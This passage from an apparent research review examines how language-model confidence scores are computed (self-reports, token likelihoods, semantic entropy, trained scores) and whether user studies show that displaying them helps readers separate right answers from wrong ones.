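Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they asked models for a confidence percentage for each of the four options. The chat versions of the six models had calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.71. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so a model that replied "100%" every time would have had an error of 0.75. Presenting the option as the user's answer lowered the percentages by 18.1 points on average.

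Kumaran's main experiment tested what the ratings measure. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the same rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model chose to give it. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUC for giving the answer was on average 0.16 higher than the AUC for correctness. Scores from token likelihoods showed no reliable difference between the two AUCs.

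This gap alone doesn't prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness, because it would also appear if the ratings were rough estimates of correctness and the model withheld every answer with a low rating. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token likelihoods could predict. In the four models that answer without writing out their reasoning first, the remainder of the labelled-scale ratings still predicted the model's choice (a median AUC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). If token likelihoods capture most of the model's evidence about correctness, as the test assumes, a high self-reported percentage partly reflects the model's tendency to give an answer rather than withhold it, which is of little use to someone looking for its mistakes.

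For these four models, token likelihoods separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for self-reported confidence. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, self-reported confidence had the higher AUC in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. By the time a reasoning model writes the answer letter, its working has usually settled on an option, so the probability of that letter no longer reflects any earlier uncertainty.

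A program can also derive a number from the model's wording. Tao and colleagues used people's ratings of hedged sentences to train a small model that converts phrases such as "I believe" into scores. They then told language models to hedge when unsure. On the same questions, the hedges of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUC of 0.82, while the percentages it wrote had an AUC of 0.49. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the percentages were better, at 0.72 against 0.53 for the hedges. A method that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

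### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

A model that has a firm answer tends to repeat it, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time. To measure this, a program sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the replies by meaning. In the method Kossen and colleagues describe, a second language model compares pairs of replies and groups them together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

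Suppose a program asks a language model ten times which planet has the shortest day. Seven answers name Jupiter, two name Mercury and one names Saturn. The sampling agreement for Jupiter is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, so the display would show 70%.

Semantic entropy summarises how widely the replies are spread over all the groups. With p as each group's share,

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

= −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1)

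= 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten replies with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give the maximum of 2.30. If the other three replies had all named Mercury, the agreement for Jupiter would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because there would be only one alternative answer.

Entropy describes the question as a whole, so the reply "Saturn" has the same entropy as "Jupiter", although its agreement is 0.1. Entropy is also not a percentage, so a designer has to convert it before showing it to readers. A fuller version of the method weights the groups by token likelihood, but the version above needs only the text of the replies and works with any commercial model.

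The agreement between replies depends on the model's randomness setting. With no randomness, the model gives the same reply ten times and the agreement is always 100%. With randomness, ten replies give only a rough estimate. If a model would name Jupiter 70% of the time in the long run, the standard deviation of the share in ten replies is about 14 points, so repeated runs would often show anything from 50% to 90%. More replies reduce this error but take more computation, and even five to ten replies take about five to ten times as much as one.

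Consistent errors are a more serious problem. If seven of the ten replies had named Mercury, the program would have shown 70% beside a wrong answer. A misconception common in the model's training text can produce the same wrong answer every time, and taking more samples doesn't help.

Kossen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations during a single reply, whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. This adds almost no computation and avoids having to sample several replies, but it requires access to the activations and was less accurate than full sampling in their experiments.

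In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten replies from a model to each of several thousand questions, added hedges that matched how much the replies agreed, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged replies. After training, the model could hedge this way in a single reply. On a scale where 1 means the hedges match the agreement perfectly and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it, OLMo 2 13B, an open-weight model, went from 0.52 to 0.78. The training used no information about which answers were right, so the model can still state a wrong answer confidently if its samples agree on it.

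### Trained confidence

Trained confidence does use that information. Kapoor and colleagues, who also tested the resulting scores on users, gathered about 20,000 questions from 16 existing collections, had each model answer them, and graded every answer as right or wrong. They then fine-tuned each model to predict the grade from the question and the answer. The confidence score for a new answer is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to "yes, correct". They used 2,000 held-back questions to adjust these probabilities so that they better matched the share of right answers.

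Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods it was compared with, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. The fine-tuning included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Adding this penalty reduced the average calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 but hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716.

The grades can be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade open answers, and in a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from those of human graders by an average of 8.7 points. The fine-tuned model also learns from the incorrect grades.

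Trained scores can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Kapoor and colleagues tested theirs on 62 programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. The AUC was higher with the trained score than with P(true) for all three models, rising from 0.662 to 0.851 for Mistral 7B and from 0.569 to 0.800 for Llama 2 7B. But Llama 2 solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so its AUC depends on how the scores ranked those two answers. Calibration became slightly worse for two of the three models.

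In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with unrelated wrong options, so the grades matched only the questions. Training on this data produced much worse confidence scores than training on the original data, but they were still better than one might expect. Part of a trained score is therefore an estimate of how hard the question is, which a reader may already be able to judge from the topic.

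This also means one model can score another's answers. After training, Mistral 7B separated Llama 2 7B's right and wrong answers better than Llama 2 did. A developer could therefore train an open-weight model to score the answers of a commercial model that returns only text, as long as someone grades enough of them.

### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

A designer can correct poor calibration. If answers scored 95% are right 70% of the time, the program can show 70% instead. As long as the correction keeps the answers in the same order, it doesn't change the AUC. The AUC is therefore a better guide than calibration to how much a score could help a reader find mistakes.

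Tao and colleagues compared several methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right. The table gives the AUCs for some of their models. The sampling column is based on semantic entropy or a close variant, and a dash means they reported no result.

| Model | Self-reported | Sampling | Perplexity | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
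| GPT-5 mini | 0.81 | 0.73 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.84 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Self-reported confidence ranges from useless to the best result in the table. Results from sampling vary less, at least for the models Tao and colleagues tried it on. Kapoor and colleagues compared the methods on exam questions with older models, and found that sampling separated right answers from wrong ones poorly while self-reported confidence did relatively well. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't carry over between settings.

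Some of these AUCs may overstate how well the scores would help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a confidence of zero. Suppose a model answers 20 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and refuses another 40. If its scores for the 60 attempted answers are no better than random, the AUC for those answers is 0.5. Including the refusals as wrong answers with zero confidence raises it to 0.75. A reader doesn't need a score to notice a refusal, so the AUC for attempted answers is the relevant one.

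The AUC range of 0.70 to 0.85 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* comes from three earlier studies. One found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Another found that GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79. The third found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on facts in biographies, partly below the range. A score on a commercial product could easily be worse, since Kumaran found AUCs from 0.51 to 0.77 for self-reported confidence.

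The review also simulates using such scores to withhold answers without a reader's involvement. In the simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its scores are well calibrated with an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding the lowest-scoring answers, the system would have to discard 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%. A reader who relied only on the score would face the same choice between accepting errors and rejecting right answers.

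### How much a reader could gain

Readers also have their own impressions, which they can combine with the score. None of the studies above calculates how much this could help, but the signal detection model from the first section gives an estimate. The figures below are original calculations from that model, not experimental results.

Suppose that the scores, after suitable rescaling, form two bell curves of equal width, as the reader's impressions do in that model. Then the AUC follows from d′:

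AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose also that the reader's impression and the score are independent, so that among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, knowing one tells us nothing about the other. A reader who gives each source the ideal weight, in proportion to its d′, then reaches

combined d′ = √(d′reader² + d′score²)

For a reader with a d′ of 1 (an AUC of 0.76) and a score with a d′ of 0.95 (an AUC of 0.75), the combined d′ is √(1 + 0.91) = 1.38, which is an AUC of 0.84. The table repeats the calculation for other readers and scores.

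| Reader without a score | With a score of AUC 0.63 | With a score of AUC 0.75 | With a score of AUC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.59 (d′ 0.32) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| AUC 0.76 (d′ 1) | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| AUC 0.92 (d′ 2) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The readers in the first row are close to those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. They could gain the most, but nearly all of that gain comes from following the score, because their own impressions add only about one point to a score of 0.75. An expert in the bottom row gains little from any of the scores.

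Without a score, a reader with a d′ of 1 who judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and has no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, makes the correct decision 69% of the time. The three scores would raise this to 71%, 76% and 81%. Most user studies are too small to detect a two-point gain, so an experiment with a weak score may find no benefit even if every participant uses the score perfectly.

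The model's confidence score is probably not independent of the reader's own judgment. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a widespread misconception can mislead both the model and the reader. For example, both might conclude from Mercury's short year that it has the shortest day. The score is then high for wrong answers that the reader was already inclined to believe. Trained scores can also overlap with the reader's judgment because both may depend on how hard the question looks.

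If the reader's impression and the score have a correlation of ρ among right answers and also among wrong ones, the formula becomes

combined d′² = (d′reader² + d′score² − 2ρ × d′reader × d′score) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the reader's ratings and the model's scores have a correlation of 0.5, a score with AUC 0.75 raises the reader's AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.84 if there were no correlation. A score with AUC 0.85 raises it to 0.86 instead of 0.90, and the score with AUC 0.63 gives almost no improvement. The studies of model confidence can't supply the real correlation, because measuring it requires readers' ratings and the model's scores for the same answers.

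These figures also depend on readers knowing how much weight to give the score. If the reader with an AUC of 0.76 ignores their own impression and follows a score with an AUC of 0.63, their AUC falls to 0.63, and they would have done better with plain text.

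## Experiments that show one percentage for the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment (see the first section for its basic design) compares language model answers shown with and without the model's self-reported confidence as a percentage. People who saw the percentage accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but the experiment is too small to rule out chance.

### Four versions of the same medical answers

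Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. They required a university degree and experience with language models, and turned away anyone who worked in medicine. The study used eight yes/no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, a fungal skin infection, and whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for acne. Each of the model's answers consisted of an explanation and a list of sources.

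One group saw only this text. The percentage group also saw a horizontal bar with a caption such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%", in which a longer red segment meant more uncertainty.

For the reasoning-step group, the model divided its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it. Participants saw these parts linked in a diagram, each with an uncertainty percentage. For the word-shading group, words were shaded red if the model had given them a low token likelihood, with darker red for lower values. Participants could hover over a word to see its number and set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stayed red.

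The table gives the share of model answers that each group accepted. An answer counts as accepted if the participant's final yes or no matched the model's. The d′ and criterion values were calculated from these pooled rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Shown with the text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
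| No score | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 points | 0.99 | −0.42 | 65.7% |
| Percentage for the answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 points | 0.57 | −0.45 | 61.7% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 points | 0.89 | −0.46 | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 points | 0.97 | −0.69 | 64.8% |

The criterion is almost the same with the percentage as without a score, so the percentage did not make people generally more or less willing to accept answers. People who saw the percentage had a lower d′ because they accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones. With word shading, people accepted more of both right and wrong answers, and d′ barely changed. Villavicencio and colleagues found that this rise was significant, but that neither the percentage nor the scores on reasoning steps significantly changed overall acceptance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

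### Could the percentage have made people worse at spotting errors?

Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between correctness and condition, so they did not establish that any display changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The test may also have left out the group that saw plain text, as the first section explains.

Each group made 192 judgments of right answers and 192 of wrong ones. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a standard error of about 6.5 points for the difference between two groups' acceptance gaps. The acceptance gap is 14.3 points smaller with the percentage than without a score. That is a little over two standard errors, which would usually count as significant.

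The paper's results section also gives slightly different acceptance rates, estimated from a statistical model. By these estimates, people without a score accepted 82.7% of right answers and 51.7% of wrong ones, while people with the percentage accepted 76.6% and 55.1%. The percentage then shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers by only 9.5 points, or about one and a half standard errors. These rates give d′ values of 0.90 without a score, 0.60 with the percentage, 0.87 with scores on reasoning steps and 1.02 with word shading. The percentage group has the lowest d′ under both sets of rates, but the highest d′ belongs to the group without a score under the first set and to the word shading group under the second.

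The judgments are not independent either, because everyone judged the same eight answers. A single question that confused the percentage group could account for much of the difference. Pooling also hides variation between people. When participants have different cut-offs, d′ from pooled rates is usually lower than the average of their individual values. Each person judged only four right and four wrong answers, which is too few to measure those individual values well.

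The researchers chose the group size to detect a doubling of the odds of a yes/no outcome, such as accepting an answer, between groups, not a change in the gap between right and wrong answers. Still, a large benefit looks unlikely from the data. With the estimates more favorable to the percentage, the rough calculation gives a 95% interval from a gap 22 points smaller than with plain text to one 3 points larger.

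### The numbers that participants saw

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the percentages may have failed because language models are often overconfident. The numbers on the screen don't fit this explanation well. For seven of the eight answers, they were:

| Question | Model's answer | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Did dupilumab receive US approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis? | No (wrong) | 87% |
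| Is there more antihistamine in Benadryl than in Rhinocort? | No (wrong) | 75% |
| Has the US regulator approved spironolactone for acne? | Yes (wrong) | 55% |
| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella? | Yes (wrong) | 42% |
| Is uveitis a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis? | Yes (right) | 52% |
| Is fever a common symptom of jock itch? | No (right) | 21% |
| Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles? | No (right) | 7% |

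The average uncertainty was 65% for the wrong answers and 27% for the right ones. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 right-wrong pairs that these seven answers form, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Even if the remaining right answer had the highest uncertainty of all, the AUC for the eight answers would be 0.69. The researchers describe the questions as balanced for the size of the uncertainty, but the wrong answers still tended to have higher uncertainty than the right ones.

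A participant who accepted every answer with an uncertainty below 50% and rejected the rest would have judged five of the seven correctly. The percentage was therefore informative about these answers, but participants as a group didn't benefit from it. This is more troubling than if the percentage had been uninformative, because a better score might not have helped.

The bar's wording may be part of the reason. People are used to seeing a high percentage as a sign of quality, and someone who glanced at "87%" and a long bar could have taken it for confidence. That mistake would lead a reader to trust the wrong answers more and the right answers less, and participants' ratings moved this way. On the five-point scale, average confidence in the model's wrong answers was 2.80 without a score and 3.09 with the percentage, while for right answers it was 4.20 without and 3.91 with.

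This explanation remains a guess. The participants had completed a tutorial and comprehension questions, which should have caught some misreadings. The effect of correctness on these ratings did not differ significantly between groups either. One participant in the percentage group described having to "really dig" to check an answer at around 50%, which suggests that the number prompted some checking. An experiment could test the explanation by showing the same values to one group as uncertainty and to another as confidence.

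### Confidence and checking

Participants' average confidence in the model's answers hardly differed between groups, ranging from 3.44 to 3.62. Their confidence in their own final answers was 4.25 without a score, and significantly lower with the percentage (4.09) and with scores on reasoning steps (3.96). Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants in every group were sure of themselves but got about a third of the questions wrong. The lower confidence did not lead to better answers.

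The percentage had no significant effect on how often people opened the links or searched the web overall, but it may have affected which answers they looked into. People in the percentage group reported basing their final answer partly on their own web search for 53.1% of wrong answers and 38.4% of right ones, a significant difference. In the group that saw no score, the figures were 57.0% and 48.3%, and the difference was not significant. Most of the change came from less searching on right answers, which would save effort if people could catch the errors they investigated.

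One participant who reported careful checking and high confidence still got only half of the questions right. The sources the model listed did not always help, because some links were broken or irrelevant. A careful reader could sometimes find a clue in the list that a claim was wrong. For example, under the claim that the US regulator had approved spironolactone for acne, the model listed a source entitled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means that doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved.

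Scores on reasoning steps reduced checking much more. Participants clicked on links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% without a score, and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. They also reported basing their answers on the model more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Their acceptance rates were still close to those of people who saw plain text, and their accuracy was about the same, but checking less is no advantage if people skip the checks that matter in more serious cases.

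The participants were also sceptical to begin with. Many of those who saw no score said they checked answers because they knew language models make mistakes. A percentage may have more effect on people who would otherwise not check.

### Better and worse scores for the same model

Villavicencio and colleagues tested only one whole-answer score, so their experiment can't show whether people use a better score more than a worse one. Kapoor and colleagues, whose training method appears in the previous section, had tested this in 2024 in what they call a preliminary user study. Each of their 181 participants answered 60 four-option exam questions from MMLU. Participants learned the correct answer after each question and could see their running score.

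Most groups had about 20 people. One group worked without a language model, and others saw a model's answer with no score. The remaining groups saw an answer with one of three scores:

- a zero-shot score, which the researchers got by prompting the model without training it to judge its answers;
- a trained score, from a model fine-tuned on graded answers;
- a random score, drawn with equal probability from anywhere between 0% and 100%.

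The main comparison used answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5's answers from an earlier study. The earlier team had picked questions so that GPT-3.5 did well in biology, computer science and foreign policy and badly in mathematics. Participants accepted nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers, which was sensible given its high accuracy, so a confidence score could add little. The researchers switched to Mistral to get a more varied mix of right and wrong answers.

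With the trained score, people agreed with Mistral more often when the number was high than when it was low. With the random score, agreement did not depend much on the number. The zero-shot scores varied too little to give people much information. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that users respond to confidence scores when the scores are informative.

The plots don't quite prove this. A trained score is lower for hard questions and implausible answers, which people might reject anyway, so agreement could rise with the score even among people who never looked at it. A random score is unrelated to the question, so it can't produce this pattern by accident. A cleaner test would look up the trained scores for Mistral's answers that people saw without a score, and check whether agreement followed those scores less closely than it did when the scores were shown. The published comparison of agreement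 doesn't include the group that saw no score.

If people did ignore the random numbers, the feedback probably helped them. After seeing a few wrong answers with high confidence, they could work out that the number was useless. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom rarely finds out within a minute whether the answer was right.

### Why average accuracy did not rise

The largest difference in accuracy was between people who worked alone and people who had any help from a model. The kind of score made little difference to average accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues report that scores helped the weakest participants most, but they plot the results without giving numeric averages. In groups of 20, a few unusually weak or strong people can produce such a pattern. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would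 be about three points, and a five-point gain would probably go undetected.

The researchers also measured "reliance sensibility", the share of questions on which a participant gave the model's answer when it was right or a different answer when it was wrong. Like accuracy, this measure depends on how often the model is right, so an increase would not by itself show that participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

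The two measures can favour opposite decisions. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a four-option question and the reader knows nothing about the subject. Accepting the model's answer gives the reader a 40% chance of getting the question right, while rejecting it and guessing among the other three options gives only 20%. But rejecting it counts as sensible reliance whenever the model is wrong, which is 60% of the time.

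To be right as often as possible, such a reader should accept any answer with a calibrated confidence above 25%. Participants described much higher cut-offs in their comments. One became very sceptical below 50%, another accepted almost everything above 45% and thought harder about the rest, and a third grew comfortable with anything above 40%. Some also considered how much they knew themselves. One person chose their own answer when the model's confidence was low and they thought they knew better, and another followed the model regardless of its confidence when they had no idea.

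These cut-offs may not have been mistakes, because a 50% score doesn't always mean a 50% chance. When a question has four options and only one can be right, the confidence scores for all four should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that these scores added up to between roughly 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. If the total is near 200%, scaling it down to 100% turns a score of 50% into about 25%. A person who learned from feedback to distrust scores below 50% might therefore have found roughly the right cut-off for an inflated score.

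The same reasoning may explain a result that Palod and colleagues cite from earlier research on AI advice. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores. If a low-scored answer is still more likely to be right than any the reader could replace it with, the best decision is to accept it, and the score should affect only how sure the reader is. Scores can improve accuracy only if the reader knows something about the subject, can check the answer, or sees scores low enough to make another option more likely to be right.

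In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, participants probably had little medical knowledge, but they could search the web. There were only two options, so an uncertainty above 50% suggested that the other option was more likely to be right. The researchers also report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately and include a larger group that saw plain text. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, they did not compare informative scores with uninformative ones.

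### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

Researchers can make this comparison more precisely by simulating the AI. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice presented as coming from an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers used no language model. They wrote the advice in advance so that it was right for 50% of the puzzles, compared with the 26% that people got right in a pilot study.

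Fregosi and colleagues also assigned the confidence, using words instead of a percentage. Each piece of advice was labelled, in Italian, as highly, moderately or slightly confident. In eight puzzles, confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. In seven this was reversed, and in the other five confidence was moderate. The researchers call the labels in the first group "calibrated" and those in the second "miscalibrated". Calibration normally describes many answers together, so in this report's terms, the labels discriminated perfectly in the first group and ranked the answers backwards in the second.

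Participants' accuracy rose after they saw the advice, by 20 percentage points (confidence interval 18 to 23) on puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points (confidence interval 0 to 4) on puzzles with misleading labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also report how often people followed wrong advice after first answering correctly, and how often they ignored right advice after first answering incorrectly. They report these results as odds ratios, which convert roughly into the following shares.

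| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | just under two thirds | about one in seven |
| Abandoned a right first answer after wrong advice | about one third | about one in eight |

People followed highly confident advice far more often than less confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, on puzzles with fitting labels, they accepted about two thirds of the right advice and an eighth of the wrong advice (d′ of about 1.5). On puzzles with misleading labels, they accepted about a seventh of the right advice and just under a third of the wrong advice (d′ of about −0.6). These values are again approximate and original to this report. Accuracy rose on puzzles with fitting labels because people better separated right advice from wrong, but the researchers had already done that sorting when they assigned the labels.

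Accuracy still rose slightly with misleading labels because most first answers were wrong. Switching from one wrong answer to another did not lower accuracy, and the few people who accepted correct advice despite its low confidence raised it.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants might have sensed, without being told, when the labels were unreliable. They note that people rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But people also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), and this preference explains the main results even if participants couldn't detect bad labels. The label matched whether the advice was correct in only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, so participants who could sense unreliability should have largely ignored the labels.

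In Kapoor and colleagues' study, people did seem to ignore random scores. They got feedback after every question, which Fregosi and colleagues' procedure does not include, and this may explain the difference. The wording may also contribute, because "highly confident" is easier to grasp than a percentage and participants can't see that the phrase came from a script.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. The puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder, or their wrong advice more tempting, so part of the 18-point difference may have nothing to do with confidence. People did much worse with misleading confidence than with fitting confidence, but no group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind is better or worse than showing no confidence.

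Fregosi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. Both results can be true. If an exaggerated score keeps the answers in the same order, people can still tell which ones to doubt, and the exaggeration may persuade them to give useful advice more weight. But a label that reverses the order leads people to the wrong answers.

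### How a few confident errors change the use of a number

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a simulated question-answering system to test how people respond when a confidence score is misleading for a while and accurate the rest of the time. They first tried real trivia questions, but participants searched for the answers to earn more money. They then invented questions, such as which painting was found in a hidden vault in 2020, so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

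Each participant saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they had been right. The researchers collected about 18,000 of these judgments.

In its normal mode, the system was right 70% of the time. Right answers were given a random confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers one between 20% and 55%. All answers above 55% were therefore right, all those below 45% were wrong, and only those in between were uncertain. These settings imply an AUC of about 0.96, far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of real model scores on factual questions. The best strategy is to accept every answer above 45%, which gives the correct judgment 91% of the time, compared with 70% for accepting all answers.

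People who saw only the normal mode judged correctly 89% of the time. Because the questions were invented, they had almost nothing else to judge by, so they must have learned to sort the answers by the number. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that people can use a percentage to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the conditions were unusually favorable, with a nearly perfect confidence score, immediate feedback, a cash reward and no persuasive explanation to distract people from the number.

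Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. Their average bet was 5 cents instead of 7, and they judged correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40% reduced bets less. After the point where the misleading answers ended, the normal group earned 5.2 cents per question, the group that saw underconfident right answers earned 4.2 cents, and the group that saw confident wrong answers earned 4.0 cents.

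Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the system. But participants bet on their own judgment of whether an answer was right, and they could bet just as much on it being wrong. A smaller bet therefore means that they had become less sure they could tell whether the system was right. It doesn't show that they rejected more answers.

The fall from 89% to 78% is also hard to interpret because it's not clear whether the average includes the five misleading answers. A person who used the confidence number sensibly would get all five wrong, which alone would lower their score on 60 questions by about 8 points. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how many confident errors people saw and reported results separately for the last 20 questions, long after the system had returned to normal.

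| Confident errors seen earlier | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgments, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

People who had seen five errors bet 1.5 cents less than those who had seen none, but their judgments were almost as good. Other groups did somewhat worse, without a steady trend. The errors therefore did more lasting damage to people's certainty than to their ability to judge answers.

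The paper doesn't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so either caution or confusion could explain the remaining loss. Caution alone could cause a large drop. If participants had raised their cut-off from 45% to about 58%, they would have rejected nearly a third of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Their accuracy would have fallen to 78%, even though the score separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

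The researchers' attempts to predict participants' behaviour support this distinction between certainty and sorting. Always guessing the more common decision correctly predicted 69% of participants' choices to accept or reject an answer. Using the current confidence score raised this to 82%, and adding the person's history raised it only to 82–85%, depending on the method. The current score alone hardly improved predictions of bet size. The average error was 3.2 cents when the prediction was the same for everyone, 2.9 cents with the current score and about 2 cents with the history. Part of the improvement from the history arises because some people always bet more than others.

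Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people later bet less on both kinds of question, and slightly less on the kind that had contained the errors (5.0 cents against 5.4). If someone uses one chatbot for many topics, a few confident errors in one topic could make them rely less on accurate scores in another.

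## Experiments that mark uncertain words by token likelihood

A percentage for a whole answer can warn readers to be careful, but it doesn't show which part to check. With token likelihoods, a program can color the low-probability words, much as a spell checker underlines possible misspellings. Whether this helps depends on how often those words are wrong.

### How a program turns probabilities into colored words

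Villavicencio and colleagues describe how they produced the word shading in their medical experiment. Their program ignores punctuation and formatting symbols and joins word-pieces back into words. For each word, it averages the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities and calculates

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word made of a single token with a probability of 0.35 gets an uncertainty of 65%. Participants saw a word's uncertainty percentage when they hovered over it.

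Averaging can hide uncertainty about a word made of several tokens. The first token often determines the rest. *SH2* (2024), a paper on making language models more truthful, includes examples of models giving high probabilities to continuations such as "nesday". Suppose a model gives "Wed" a probability of 0.30 and then "nesday" 0.99. The probability of "Wednesday" is about 0.30, an uncertainty of 70%. But averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, √(0.30 × 0.99) ≈ 0.54, an uncertainty of 46%. A display that marks only words with uncertainty above 50% would leave "Wednesday" unmarked.

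The designer also has to choose a threshold. Bo and colleagues colored text red below a log probability of −1 (a probability of 0.37) and pink below −0.5 (0.61). They chose these values to mark some of the text without overwhelming the reader, not because words below them are usually wrong.

### Why an improbable word may be right

Take an invented sentence, "The museum drew huge crowds after it opened in 1932", and suppose that the museum really opened in 1923. The model might have given three of the words these probabilities:

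| Word | Probability | Uncertainty | Marked above 50%? | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huge | 0.35 | 65% | Yes | No |
| crowds | 0.90 | 10% | No | No |
| 1932 | 0.94 | 6% | No | Yes |

"Huge" has a low probability because "large" or "big" would have fitted as well. The date has a high probability, perhaps because the model's training text often repeated the wrong year. The reader sees a red warning on a harmless adjective and none on the false date. If the answer mentions 1932 again, its probability will likely be even higher, because the model computes each token's likelihood given the preceding text.

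*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that token-level uncertainty doesn't always match correctness, particularly under in-context learning, when the model works from examples or information in its prompt. This is plausible because a model can assign high probability to a false figure it copies from its prompt.

A designer can avoid some false alarms by limiting marks to "exact answer tokens", which *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) defines as tokens whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. If the question is when the museum opened, only the date qualifies. The display would then not mark "huge", but it would still fail to mark the false date.

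### Marking likely edits in computer code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared marks on improbable text with marks on text that people were likely to change. Their 30 participants, all employees of a large US technology company, had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, in which they had to correct code from OpenAI's Codex model.

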